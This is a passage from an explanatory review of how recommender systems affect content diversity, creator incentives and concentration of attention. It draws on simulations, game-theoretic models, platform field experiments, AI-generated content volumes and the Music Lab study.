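Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, retrained eight personalised algorithms 50 times on data about films, music and consumer products. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30 recommendations and rated it, usually close to 4 out of 5. The table shows results for five of the algorithms on the two datasets the paper reports in detail. Coverage is a count of items rather than a share of the catalogue.

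| Algorithm | How it works | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| iALS | Matrix factorisation | Highest in the long run | Low |
| EASE^R | Linear model of links between items | High | Low |
| UserKNN | Finds users with similar histories | Medium to high | High |
| Mult-VAE | Neural network | Medium to high | High |
| NeuMF | Neural network | Medium at best | High |

UserKNN and Mult-VAE offered the best compromise between accuracy and coverage. The two most accurate algorithms in the table recommended relatively few items. BPRMF, another form of matrix factorisation, strongly favoured popular items, so results for one matrix factorisation algorithm do not apply to all of them. Coverage also depended on the dataset. RP3β, which follows links between users and items, had some of the best coverage on a dataset with few ratings per item, but on a dense dataset its coverage was mediocre and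 fell quickly.

Nearly every algorithm reduced aggregate diversity over the 50 rounds. The only consistent exception was NeuMF on the smallest dataset. Recommended items also gained popularity much faster than they would have under random recommendations, which on one dataset would have added only about one interaction per item in each round.

The accuracy figures call for some caution because Holzleitner and colleagues tested each algorithm on a random fifth of its data, which increasingly consisted of choices the algorithm had prompted. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour systems similar to the one that shaped the data. An algorithm that keeps recommending the same few items makes users' choices easier to predict, so it can score well without matching their tastes any better.

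### If tastes follow recommendations

If recommendations change what people like, accurate predictions would not stop the loop. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a user who grows slightly keener on items that already suit them and slightly less keen on the rest. The system learns from each reaction and adjusts its recommendations. Under mild conditions, any initial preference grows stronger, and the system's estimate of the user's preferences stays constant only if there are no preferences at all. In simulations, the user eventually likes some items almost every time and others almost never. The paper assumes this drift in taste rather than measuring it. It also reports a three-week experiment at Facebook on people who often saw videos with borderline nudity. Showing them fewer such videos increased their interactions with content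 by up to 2 per cent, which suggests they had been getting too many but does not establish that their tastes had changed.

### How simulated users choose

The simulations make very different assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users know, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to them before they choose, but they pay so much more attention to the top of the list that an item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, users rely on the model's scores whenever they follow a recommendation. In the simulations by Morini and colleagues and by Holzleitner and colleagues, users pick at random from whatever the system shows them.

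Random choice makes it easier to isolate the effect of the ranking, but it leaves out how real users can limit concentration by ignoring popular items that do not suit them. When Fleder and Hosanagar recommended the single best-selling product to everyone, the Gini rose no further than under the basic collaborative filter, because many customers ignored the suggestion. When customers also had a strong desire for variety, the recommender that discounted overall popularity lowered the Gini by 0.03 instead of raising it by 0.02.

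Random choice can also make concentration look weaker than it would be in practice. If users are equally likely to pick any of 30 items, the system collects as much data on the last item as on the first, but real users tend to choose from the top of the list. Random choice could therefore bias the results in either direction. Barlacchi and colleagues use each person's record to estimate how readily that person tries new things, but they choose the probability of following a recommendation rather than estimating it from data.

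## What if creators change what they make?

The models of growth and exit mostly treat a provider's content as fixed, so a jazz channel can make more jazz, less jazz or none. But many creators could switch to pop if it brought more views. Economists model this choice as a game in which each creator picks a topic, a level of quality, or both, and their payoff depends on what everyone else picks. The game is in equilibrium when no creator could do better by changing only their own choice, though the result can still be bad for users.

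### Majority and minority audiences

Suppose 70 users want pop and 30 want jazz. Each creator makes one or the other, and the recommender splits each audience equally among the creators who serve it. If two creators both make pop, each gets 35 users. Switching to jazz would bring only 30, so neither switches and the jazz listeners get nothing they want. If three creators all make pop, each gets about 23 users, so one of them does better by switching to jazz and getting 30. The other two then get 35 each, and nobody gains by switching.

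If n creators all serve a majority of M users, one of them prefers a minority of m users when

M/m < n

With two creators, the majority has to be less than twice the size of the minority, but with ten creators it can be almost ten times as large.

*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a case just on the wrong side of this line. There are n creators and 2n users, of whom n + 1 want the same thing and the rest each want something different. With ten creators, each gets 1.1 users by sharing the majority equally but would get only 1 by serving a niche, so all ten choose the majority topic. Nine of the 20 users get nothing, although the ten creators could have served everyone by each choosing a different topic. If more creators joined, each one from the twelfth on would choose an empty niche, so it would take about 20 creators to serve everyone.

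Yao and colleagues prove that this crowding is the only equilibrium under a broad class of reward rules. These rules never pay less for a better match, and their total payout never falls when a creator's match improves. If there are many creators and each user sees K items, welfare is at most K/(K + 1) of the best possible, or half for one item and five sixths for five. The relative loss shrinks as users see more items because the majority gets value from the extra ones, but the niche users still get nothing.

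The paper's solution is to let the total payout fall when creators crowd together. In the simplest version, each of the top K creators earns the difference between their match score and that of the creator ranked K + 1. With K = 1, two identical pop creators both earn nothing, so one of them has a reason to try jazz. In the crowded example, under a rule of this kind, every equilibrium gives users the best outcome. The rule can be harsh on creators, though, because a successful imitator also eliminates the original creator's income.

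### How much can users lose?

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, prove that users never lose more than half of the best possible welfare to competition between creators, as long as creators' rewards are proportional to the value users get. This is compatible with the previous result, though the two seem to conflict, because the previous result describes a case where users lose at least 1/(K + 1) of the best possible welfare, while this one limits the loss in every case. When the system recommends a single item (K = 1), both figures are one half.

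The guarantee improves slowly with longer slates if users' choices are partly random. At a low level of randomness, it rises from 50 per cent of the best possible welfare with one item to 54 per cent with five. In small simulated games with five creators, the worst results were 58 per cent with one item and 70 per cent with five items. A guarantee about total welfare also does little for niche users, who can get nothing even when the total is above half of the best possible.

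Paying creators for views rather than value removes the guarantee. Suppose five creators can all make filler, which is worth 0.01 to each of 100 casual viewers and nothing to 10 science enthusiasts. One of the five can instead make a documentary worth 1 to each enthusiast, though casual viewers slightly prefer the filler. If all five make filler, each gets 22 views, while the documentary would get 10, so a creator paid by the view makes filler. A creator paid by value would earn 10 from the documentary and 0.2 from filler. Total value to users is 11 with the documentary and 1 without it.

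### When do creators specialise?

Creators can also compete on quality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models each item as a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. Making an item of length q costs q^c, and the platform shows each user only the best match. A creator's profit is the number of users won minus the cost.

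If two creators tied, each would want to improve slightly to win the other's users, so no fixed set of choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, creators instead choose at random from a range of items, and no item outside the range would earn more on average. Jagadeesan and colleagues ask whether this range covers one genre or several.

The answer depends on whether one item that pleases two audiences costs less to make than a separate item for each. Suppose the audiences have unrelated tastes, so their vectors are at right angles. Two specialised items, each worth q to one audience, cost 2 · q^c in total. A single item worth q to both has length √2 · q and costs 2^(c/2) · q^c. With q = 1 and c = 1, the single item costs about 1.4 and the pair costs 2. The costs are equal at c = 2, and at c = 4 the single item costs twice as much as the pair.

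Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that c = 2 is also the threshold for specialisation in this case. For two equally large audiences whose tastes are at an angle θ, an equilibrium with a single genre exists only if

c ≤ 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold rises to 4 at 60 degrees and to about 15 at 30 degrees, so similar audiences are likely to share a genre. The number of creators has no effect here, though it determines the outcome in the equal-split example.

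A shared genre has some value to minority users, but less than it has to the majority. It maximises the product of the values that all users get from it, so larger groups have more weight. If 90 per cent of users have one taste and 10 per cent have an unrelated one, the shared content is worth three times as much to a majority user as to a minority user.

Competition within a single genre drives profits to zero, but creators who specialise can make a profit. That profit would give newcomers a reason to enter the market, although the number of creators in the model is fixed.

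### Random recommendations can discourage niche content

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) holds quality fixed and lets creators choose only the direction of their content. The recommender shows an item with probability proportional to exp(match/τ), where a higher τ makes recommendations more random. Platforms may add randomness, called exploration, to learn about users' tastes.

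Suppose two equally large audiences have unrelated tastes, and four creators make content that blends both tastes and is worth 0.71 to everyone. A fifth creator can either make the same blend and get 20 per cent of all exposure, or specialise in content worth 1 to one audience and 0 to the other.

| τ | Share of own audience | Share of other audience | Specialist's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
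| 0.1 | 82% | Almost 0 | 41% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 18% |

With little randomness, specialising doubles the fifth creator's exposure. With more randomness, the blend is a better choice because the recommender shows the specialist's work to fewer of the users it suits and more of those it doesn't. Hron and colleagues prove that if recommendations are random enough, everyone making content for the average user is very nearly an equilibrium. In simulations based on film ratings and music listening, creators all converged on the same content at τ = 1 and formed several clusters when there was less randomness. However, some games of this kind have no stable outcome when each creator makes a single item.

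Exploration can therefore help a niche by correcting the platform's underestimate of an existing item, but too much exploration gives creators less reason to make such items. The model assumes that creators are equally skilled, can make anything and know exactly how the recommender will place their work. Real creators would probably respond less sharply.

### Creators who move in small steps

Even if serving a niche would increase creators' rewards, they may not find it. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) place one user at the centre of a map and four others around it. The best outcome for five creators is to serve one user each, and this is also an equilibrium. But the simulated creators can only try small changes and keep those that raise their rewards. Two ended up competing for the central user, two each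 found an outer user, and the fifth stayed between the remaining two outer users without suiting either. Moving closer to one of them would have lost it too much reward from the central user.

When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, creators moved to serve the two neglected users. The paper's general method keeps adjusting these reward weights, raising them for groups with low satisfaction and lowering them for groups already well served.

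Yao and colleagues tested a version of this on Instagram Reels for three weeks. Each arm had 3 per cent of the platform's creators and 3 per cent of its users, and users saw only content from creators in their own arm. In the treated arm, user groups with higher weights became eligible to see a wider range of new videos. Likes per view rose by 1.13 per cent, and the number of topics each user watched rose by 0.71 per cent. Likes per view rose by 0.43 per cent among the largest user groups and 1.36 per cent among the smallest, each of which made up about a quarter of traffic in total.

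Because the arms were separate, creators' responses could affect only users in the same arm. But the treatment directly changed which videos people saw, so better matching could explain the gains even if no creator changed topic. Yao and colleagues suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond.

### When tastes and content change together

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models changes in users as well as creators. After each recommendation, a user's vector moves slightly towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Creators move towards users who liked their work and away from those who didn't.

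The paper proves that, from almost any starting point, everyone ends up in one cluster or in two clusters with exactly opposite tastes. The theorem assumes that every creator has at least some minimum chance of reaching every user, and that users and creators change no faster than a set limit. The proof shows that some finite sequence of recommendations leads to one of these clustered states. Since every recommendation has a positive probability, the sequence will happen eventually, and the system can never leave that state. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, so it doesn't show that a real platform would polarise within a relevant period.

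Two common ways to increase variety, adding a diversity bonus to the ranking and showing everyone a few random items, don't prevent this outcome. Limiting recommendations to each user's k best matches can help. With n creators, about n/k separate clusters can then last indefinitely, so 50 creators with k = 5 could sustain ten clusters. A minimum match score also helps if it is strict enough. In simulations, excluding only content that users dislike didn't prevent severe polarisation, but a cutoff of 0.707 reduced it.

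The table shows results after 1,000 steps with 50 creators and 100 users. A similarity of 1 means that all creators make the same content or its exact opposite.

| Creators eligible for each user (k) | Similarity among creators | Variety shown to each user | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
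| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Fifty randomly placed creators would have a similarity of about 0.27, so showing each user only their best match preserved almost all of the initial differences between creators. But each user saw practically no variety.

Strict ranking by match protects diversity in Lin and colleagues' model, but it drives out niche providers in Mladenov and colleagues' simulations. The main difference is that Lin and colleagues' creators never leave, however small their audience. They also ignore how many rivals they have, so none of them moves from a crowded cluster to an empty one. The model also assumes that disliking something pushes people towards its opposite. This is plausible for party politics but less so for music, where a genre like jazz has no obvious opposite. When some of the users' traits stayed fixed, the system kept more of its diversity.

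### Why learning algorithms can discourage effort

Creators also decide how much effort to put into each item. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, study a platform that has to recommend new content before seeing any feedback on it, so it relies on each creator's record. Under Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, the probability of recommending a creator is mostly proportional to

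exp(η × total value of the creator's past content to this user)

The learning rate η sets how strongly the record counts. Standard versions reduce it over time, roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of periods so far. Creators pay for effort now but benefit only through later recommendations, which they discount by a factor δ per period. If effort p costs p^c, then in equilibrium

p ≤ (η · δ / (1 − δ))^(1/(c − 1))

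With δ = 0.9, c = 2 and η = 1/√t, effort is at most 9/√t. This limit falls to 0.09 after 10,000 periods and 0.009 after a million, on a scale where an effort of 1 would cancel out the benefit of one recommendation. By then, one good video barely affects a creator's chances of being recommended, so making it isn't worth the effort. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for EXP3, an algorithm that learns only from the content it recommends.

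They propose to stop recommending any creator whose effort falls below a set standard. The standard must be low enough that creators prefer meeting it to losing all future recommendations. If P creators share recommendations equally, the highest workable standard is just under (δ/P)^(1/c), which is 0.67 for two creators and 0.3 for ten in the example above. Effort then stays at that level until the final period instead of fading.

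A second algorithm gives each creator their own standard and audience. Creators with larger audiences can meet higher standards, so a creator who serves everyone can meet a standard of almost 0.95. A creator who specialises has a smaller audience, so the match has to improve enough to make up for it. With c = 4, serving two equally common tastes separately is better only if the tastes are at least about 66 degrees apart.

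Both algorithms require the platform to observe everything creators make, including what it doesn't recommend. Permanent removal would also be risky if a real platform misjudged unfamiliar content.

### Suggesting topics to creators

*Enhancing Long-Term Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes LoRe, a content-prompting system that gives creators advice without changing the ranking or the rewards. In each round, LoRe uses the genres creators made in the previous round to decide whether to suggest a genre to each creator, and which one. Creators can ignore the suggestion. The system uses reinforcement learning to find suggestions that increase total clicks over many rounds.

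The test used data from YouTube and Amazon's video games category, with language models simulating 50 creators and 100 users. Creators left after ten rounds without a click. The diversity measure is entropy, which is higher when content is spread more evenly across genres. The "reweighted rewards" row refers to the 2024 method of Yao and colleagues.

| Approach | Clicks per round (YouTube / Amazon) | Genre diversity (YouTube / Amazon) | Active creators (YouTube / Amazon) |
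|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 101 / 30 | 3.18 / 2.55 | 11.8 / 9.7 |
| Suggest the most-clicked genre | 105 / 60 | 3.19 / 2.85 | 13.8 / 11.8 |
| Reweighted rewards | 111 / 47 | 3.22 / 2.74 | 15.6 / 10.5 |
| LoRe | 127 / 81 | 3.26 / 3.46 | 16.3 / 14.7 |

LoRe did best on every measure, but on Amazon, suggesting the most popular genre to every creator also doubled clicks. The simulated creators were apparently choosing badly without advice, and part of LoRe's gain may come from correcting that. Real creators can already follow trends and watch their rivals, and they may be less willing than a language model to change genre when a platform suggests it.

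### When does an unserved niche attract a newcomer?

Whether creators stay crowded into the most popular genre depends largely on how easily new creators can enter. Suppose 900 users want pop, 100 want jazz, and a creator needs 50 users to stay viable. If there are eight creators and all make pop, each gets about 112 users, so nobody switches to jazz, even though its audience is twice what a creator needs. A tenth creator would get only 90 users from pop, so they would choose jazz. If entry is easy, the most popular genre eventually becomes so crowded that any viable niche is attractive. But a niche of 40 users stays empty however many creators join, because it is too small to support even one.

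Imitation therefore adds to the loss of diversity when creators are scarce, for instance because the work requires rare skills or expensive equipment. An advantage for established creators can instead push newcomers toward less popular genres. If incumbents hold most of the pop audience and a newcomer could expect only 20 pop listeners, jazz is the newcomer's better choice even with eight creators on the platform. The incumbents have less reason to switch.

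The newcomer also has to reach the niche. If the recommender has too little data on a new jazz creator and finds only 40 of the 100 jazz listeners, the creator isn't viable. Delay also makes entry harder, because some listeners may leave the platform and others may come to prefer pop. Once fewer than 50 jazz listeners remain, a new jazz creator isn't viable even if the recommender finds them all.

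## Do real creators produce more when they get more attention?

The supply loop works only if creators make more when they get more attention. Field experiments show that they do, but by much less than is required for an early lead to grow in the models. There is far less evidence on whether creators leave when they lose attention.

### Fewer stars in the feed

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment on a large video platform. For eight days in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators to a random tenth of users. These creators made up less than 0.05 per cent of all creators. The researchers followed 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month, about half of whom were in the treated group.

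Treated users saw creators with about 26 per cent fewer followers than those the control group saw. Treated users spent 1.34 per cent less time watching and uploaded 2.71 per cent more videos. Over the next two years, their videos got about as many likes, comments and shares as the control group's, so there is no sign that quality fell.

This experiment changed what people watched, not how much attention they received as creators, so it does not test whether creators produce more when they get more attention. Treated users may have uploaded more because they spent less time watching, or because seeing less popular creators made success look more achievable. Either way, a feed dominated by popular creators may lead its viewers to post less, and most models of the feedback between attention and production leave out this effect.

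### Boosting randomly chosen creators

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, studies a more direct test on an Asian short-video platform. The test covered 960,401 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, a group that makes up about 99 per cent of the platform's creators. For two weeks in March 2022, the ranking algorithm gave extra weight to videos from half of them. Their exposure was 265.65 per cent higher than the control group's, but they uploaded only 5.87 per cent more videos. Likes and comments per view did not change significantly. Among those who uploaded anything, boosted creators also posted on slightly more days and replied to comments more often.

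Creators who already had relatively many views added about seven times as many videos as the rest. But they were already making far more videos, and the regression results imply that their output rose by about 3 per cent and the others' by about 6 per cent. These percentages do not establish which group was more responsive, because the boost may not have raised exposure by the same percentage in both groups.

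The boost had a much larger effect on followers. Boosted creators gained almost four times as many new followers as the control group, and the more popular ones gained the most. This estimate is imprecise because a few creators had enormous gains, but it suggests that an early lead could grow through followers even if the creator makes hardly any extra videos.

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analyse a similar experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from a third of them by 16. That third received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. In the following two weeks, they posted 38.9 tweets on average instead of 38.3, an increase of 1.7 per cent.

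The response was small partly because the boost worked unevenly. The median user got eight engagements in both groups, so most of the extra attention went to a minority of users.

Comparing the two groups gives about 0.0015 extra tweets per extra engagement. Mummalaneni and colleagues get 0.042 when they instead estimate the effect for each user and average the results. The first figure gives more weight to users who received the most extra engagement, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, an additional like does much less to encourage people who already get many.

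Users also passed some of the attention on. Each engagement they received led them to give about 0.1 more engagements to other people's tweets.

### Likes, comments and awards

Creators can respond only to attention they know about. In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that creators on the video app Kwai can see likes and comments but not how long people watched. Creators who receive more likes and comments are more likely to post again. A recommender that maximises watch time could therefore give a creator a large audience but few likes or comments to encourage them.

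*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) uses two billion Reddit posts to study how much people post after their first viral post. A post needs only 21 upvotes, Reddit's version of likes, to count as viral, which puts it in roughly the top fifth of posts. Over the next month, posting rose by 183 per cent, from about one post to about three. Reddit does not pay most users and most are anonymous, so money and fame are unlikely to explain the increase. In a sample of 9,000 TikTok creators, posting rose by 190 per cent.

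On both sites, posting jumped just after the viral post and then gradually declined. Average quality did not fall on Reddit, and likes per view rose on TikTok. But these estimates are observational, and posting on Reddit had already risen slightly in the two days before the viral post. Part of the increase may have come from a burst of enthusiasm or a good idea that would have led to more posts anyway.

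Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. People who received three comments made about 15 per cent more posts in the following week, but those who received six did not post more on average. Other Reddit users were more likely to downvote the comments in the six-comment group and to accuse the accounts of being bots. When he analysed them separately, well-received comments increased posting and unpopular ones reduced it. The experiment covered 12 hand-picked forums, and only about 2 per cent of the 90,000 people it tracked received comments. It is better evidence that attention can encourage posting than of how large the effect is across Reddit.

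Awards can lead people to produce more content but make it less varied. In *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (2019), Burtch, He and colleagues found that receiving an award on Reddit made people 6.6 per cent more likely to post again and made their posts about 40 per cent longer. The new posts were also more similar to the recipients' earlier ones, especially the one that had won the award.

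The later version of the study, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, reports that 905 users received awards at random and that newcomers responded most strongly. Newcomers' posts tend to be more novel than established members' posts, so encouraging newcomers can give the community more novel content overall, even if each recipient becomes more repetitive. But when a recommender's catalogue grows because creators repeat their successes, it gains less variety than its size suggests.

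### What shape does the response have?

In the earlier two-provider example, output is proportional to engagement raised to the power *a*, and a lead grows only if *a* is above 1. Dividing the logarithm of the change in output by the logarithm of the change in attention gives a rough value of *a* for each experiment. The table includes a 2016 Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues, which Srinivasan cites.

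| Experiment | Increase in attention (per cent) | Increase in output (per cent) | Implied exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, ranking boost | 170 (engagement) | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| Asian video platform, ranking boost | 266 (exposure) | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Facebook, more feedback from friends | 10 (feedback) | 0.7 | 0.07 |

These exponents are all far below 1. With an exponent of 0.04, a provider's share of the items in the illustration would fall from 55 to 50.2 per cent in one period.

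The long-run response could be larger. The two ranking boosts lasted about two weeks, and creators had no reason to expect them to continue. A creator who gains a lasting audience might buy better equipment, hire an editor or leave another job. Most people in these experiments were also probably posting without pay, whereas YouTube shares advertising revenue widely, so a larger audience there can bring in money for more production. The exponents are therefore weak evidence about professional channels and media companies.

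Srinivasan's results on viral posts suggest that creators post more when they get more attention, but that the effect levels off. On Reddit, posting increased by about as much after 21 upvotes as after more than 500. This resembles the model in which a provider's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of feedback, and it implies that attention encourages much less posting when it is concentrated on a few creators. For example, a hundred upvotes would lead to more new posts if ten people got ten each than if one person got them all.

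Even if average output rises smoothly with attention, individual creators may still have a threshold of views below which they quit. Suppose 100 creators each have a different threshold, from 1 to 100 views. If they all get the same number of views, raising that number by one keeps one more creator active, so the total rises in a straight line even though each threshold is sharp. A small loss of exposure could still make creators near their thresholds quit.

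### Do creators leave when attention falls?

The ranking boosts provide little evidence about whether creators leave when they lose attention, because the boosted creators gained it. Other creators must have lost some exposure, since a boost only helps if it raises some posts above others. If Twitter had multiplied every tweet's score by 16, the ranking would have stayed the same and nobody would have gained. But the boosted creators made up such a small part of each platform that the others lost very little each.

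In one natural experiment, China blocked access to Wikipedia, which reduced the audience for contributors outside the block. Those contributors then wrote less, according to a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu that Srinivasan cites. They may have cared about having readers, but losing fellow editors could also have made contributing less attractive. The drop in contributions also does not mean that people left for good.

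Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Foerderer and colleagues that examined streaming platforms after star performers left. The remaining creators produced 16.7 to 20.4 per cent less, mainly because they cut back rather than quit. The effect was smaller for creators with more followers or more varied content. A star's departure changes competition as well as the audience, so these figures do not measure the response to lost exposure alone. They are still a better fit for models in which supply shrinks gradually than for models in which a provider works at full output until it suddenly leaves.

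None of these results gives the probability that a creator will leave after losing a given share of their exposure. For niche users, that probability matters more than how much creators increase their output when they get more attention, because niche users can lose their only good provider even if large providers never expand.

### Better matching can reduce output

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, show how more accurate recommendations could weaken the incentive to produce. In their model, each creator has a fixed subject and chooses only how many items to make. If creator i makes x_i items and matches user j with strength w_ij, the creator's share of that user's attention is

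x_i · exp(β · w_ij) / Σ_k x_k · exp(β · w_kj)

A higher β makes recommendations follow the match more strictly. At β = 0, they depend only on the number of items. Each creator's payoff is the sum of their shares across all users, minus their production costs.

Suppose there is one type of user and two creators, with matches of 0.8 and 0.6. Each item costs c to make. If a creator's share is s, making slightly more items raises it at a rate of s(1 − s)/x. Each creator keeps adding items until this gain equals the cost, so

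x = s(1 − s)/c

The two shares add up to 1, so s(1 − s) is the same for both creators and they make the same number of items. The table shows what happens as the platform ranks more strictly.

| β | Better match's share of attention (per cent) | Average match for users | Total output (β = 0 is 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.70 | 100 |
| 5 | 73 | 0.75 | 79 |
| 10 | 88 | 0.78 | 42 |
| 20 | 98 | 0.80 | 7 |

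With strict ranking, the better-matched of two creators gets nearly all the attention no matter how much either makes. Neither gains much by making more, so both cut back.

Yao and colleagues prove that, with one type of user, user satisfaction rises with β whenever creators' matches differ, but total output falls once β is high enough. Their simulations, with 1,000 users and 200 creators, show the same trade-off when users have different tastes.

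The result depends on the model's assumption that all of a creator's items match a given user equally well on average. The formula also leaves out the benefit of finding an unusually good match. In RecSim NG, items vary, so a larger catalogue can help a creator under strict ranking. Which model fits better depends on how much a creator's items differ from one another.

Yao and colleagues also look for the best level of randomness for each user. In simulations, recommendations became more random for users who liked many creators and stayed more precise for picky users. This adjustment raised a combined score for satisfaction and output by more than 20 per cent over almost strict ranking. But the score counts additional items as valuable whether or not users benefit from them, so the increase is not a 20 per cent gain in user welfare.

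The paper also describes evidence from Instagram that creators with more views tend to produce more, and that directing traffic to popular creators often reduces engagement from less prominent ones. A confidentiality agreement keeps the details private, so outsiders cannot judge how large these effects are. The small responses in the ranking experiments suggest that a platform would have to change exposure a lot to change output much, at least in the short run.

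### When extra items cost almost nothing

Generative AI weakens the link between attention and catalogue size because a creator no longer needs much time or money to make another item. In the two-creator example, if both creators need only a hundredth of the time and money per item, each makes 100 times as many items, but their shares of attention stay the same and users get no better matches on average.

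If only one creator's costs fall, volume can beat a better match. Suppose the creator with a match of 0.6 uses AI to make items at a hundredth of the other's cost. This creator then makes 100 times as many items, and the better-matched creator's share of attention is

exp(0.2β) / (exp(0.2β) + 100)

| β | Share of the better match, equal costs (per cent) | Share of the better match, rival uses AI (per cent) |
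|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 7 |
| 20 | 98 | 35 |
| 50 | Almost 100 | 99.5 |

Moderate randomness that does little harm when costs are equal can therefore let mass-produced content take over. Something similar has happened on a leading Chinese video platform, where creators of AI-generated videos got about as much total engagement as creators of human-made ones by posting in high volume, even though viewers clearly preferred the human-made videos.

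In music, uploading many tracks does not always attract listeners. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34 per cent of all new deliveries. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of streams. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because streams include decades of older music and most new tracks get few plays whoever makes them. Deezer also judged that up to 70 per cent of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, so people listened to these tracks even less than the 0.5 per cent figure suggests.

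An account with no audience can now publish thousands of items, so catalogue size is no longer a reliable sign of past engagement. The experiments suggest that it was already a weak sign for most amateur creators, whose output barely changed when their exposure more than tripled. A model that sets each provider's output according to past engagement does not describe an account that publishes heavily without an audience, and a recommender that favours large catalogues could reward easy production instead of earlier success.

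Lower costs could also help niche users. In the earlier jazz example, a creator needed 50 listeners to keep going, so an audience of 40 went unserved. If AI tools reduce that threshold to 10, the same audience could support several creators. But cheaply made items can also divide an audience that a human creator needs. If generated tracks attract 60 of 100 jazz listeners, a musician who needs 50 is left with 40 and leaves. Those 40 then lose out unless the generated music suits them as well as the musician's did.

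## Has diversity fallen on real platforms?

Consumption on a platform can become more concentrated without the recommender causing it and without users being worse off. Researchers have often measured concentration, and a few large experiments have tested whether recommenders cause it, but their results differ between platforms. There is much less evidence on whether users are worse off, and the experiments ended too soon to show whether providers would leave.

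### How much does early luck matter?

Music Lab, an artificial music market, provides some of the clearest evidence that early luck can create hits. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

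Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In each experiment, the researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people without telling them, and showed them only the counts from their own world. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between them had to come from chance and from people's responses to each other's choices.

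*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares two versions of the experiment, one with the songs in random order and one with the most downloaded songs at the top. When the order was random, people who saw the download counts had about a 20 per cent chance of playing the most popular song and a 7 per cent chance of playing one of average popularity. When the most popular songs came first, the chances were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

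Downloads became more concentrated as a result. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds that listed songs in random order, and from 0.45 to 0.56 when popular songs came first. In the latter experiment, it was only 0.19 among people who saw no download counts.

Visible counts also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Salganik and colleagues judged a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real.

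However, no song took over the whole market. The Gini coefficient levelled off in each world, and Salganik and Watts did not expect that a longer experiment would have produced very different results. This pattern is closer to the urn models in which market shares settle than to those in which one firm eventually gets every new customer.

Success also depended less on luck when people explored more. In a third experiment, 2,930 older and more international participants produced about as much inequality as before, but the same songs succeeded more consistently. Those who saw counts played about seven songs each, compared with three or four in the previous experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed.

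Greater concentration did not clearly make listeners worse off. In the experiment that listed popular songs first, people who saw counts gave the songs they played an average of 3.31 stars out of five and downloaded 1.4 songs each, compared with 3.22 stars and 1.5 songs for people who saw no counts. But the counts may have influenced the ratings, and the averages don't show whether people with unusual tastes were worse off.

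Music Lab tested the effect of showing popularity rather than personalised recommendations, so its results apply most directly to charts and bestseller lists. All 48 songs stayed available throughout, so an unlucky band could not drop out.

### Experiments with real recommenders

Personalised recommendations can spread attention by showing different people different items, but they can also concentrate it if the system keeps recommending the same popular items to everyone.

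Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyse an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some users saw products that other people had viewed along with the current item, some saw products that others had bought with it, and a control group saw no recommendations.

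Both kinds of recommendation reduced aggregate diversity, measured across product subcategories. With recommendations based on purchases, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2 to 5.6 per cent, and the top five's from 10.0 to 14.5 per cent. Within the retailer's 16 broad product categories, every statistically significant change was towards more concentration.

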